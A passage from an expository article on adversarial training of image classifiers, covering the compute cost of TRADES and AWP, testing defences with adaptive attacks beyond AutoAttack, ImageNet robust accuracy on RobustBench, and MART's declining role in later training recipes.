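| Part of the update | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---|
| Clean predictions for the attack | 1 |
| Ten PGD steps | 20 |
| Clean and attacked predictions for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights | 4 |
| Total for TRADES | 27 |
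| Additional cost of AWP | 6 |

Ordinary training comes to about 3 on this scale, so the attack accounts for most of the ninefold increase. AWP would add about 22%, more than the 8% that Wu and colleagues reported, partly because the TRADES loss needs gradients for both the clean and the attacked image. Weight averaging and label smoothing add almost no computation. The images need to be generated only once, and anyone training several networks can reuse them.

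AutoAttack is enough for the final test when comparing similar recipes, but a network with a new component should be tested with an attack designed against that component. MeanSparse, which adds a new operation to an already trained network, seemed to raise the leading CIFAR-100 network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 42.7% to 44.8%. An attack adapted to the new operation lowered the result to 42.3%, slightly below that of the network without it.

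### Larger models and the place of MART

On ImageNet, where RobustBench uses the smaller limit of ε = 4/255, the best downloadable network reaches 59.7% robust accuracy. It is a Swin-L, a large transformer, trained with masked image modelling, in which the network fills in hidden parts of a picture. None of the 29 defended ImageNet networks comes from the AWP or MART papers. The list records little about how each network was trained, so some may still use AWP as part of their training.

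Weight perturbation now appears in work on some newer kinds of model. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026), which describes AWP's perturbation as a second adversary, concerns the fine-tuning of vision-language models. Cost is an obvious barrier to wider use. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that large language models are already very expensive even without adversarial training, and that other researchers doubt whether making them robust is feasible. AWP itself adds little computation, but it requires attacked inputs, which also have to be computed.

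MART appears less often than AWP in current recipes. The two recipes with the best documented results on CIFAR-10, from 2023 and 2024, both use TRADES, the loss that MART was meant to improve on. In principle, large synthetic datasets should suit MART, because a network that cannot fit all its training images misclassifies more of them. But when both methods had extra images, MART was already less robust under AutoAttack than RST, which uses the TRADES loss.

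Two methods from 2022, moderate-margin adversarial training and margin boosting, use parts of MART. Other work mainly uses MART as a baseline, as in the comparisons by Kanai and colleagues, or as one of several training methods in studies of flatness.
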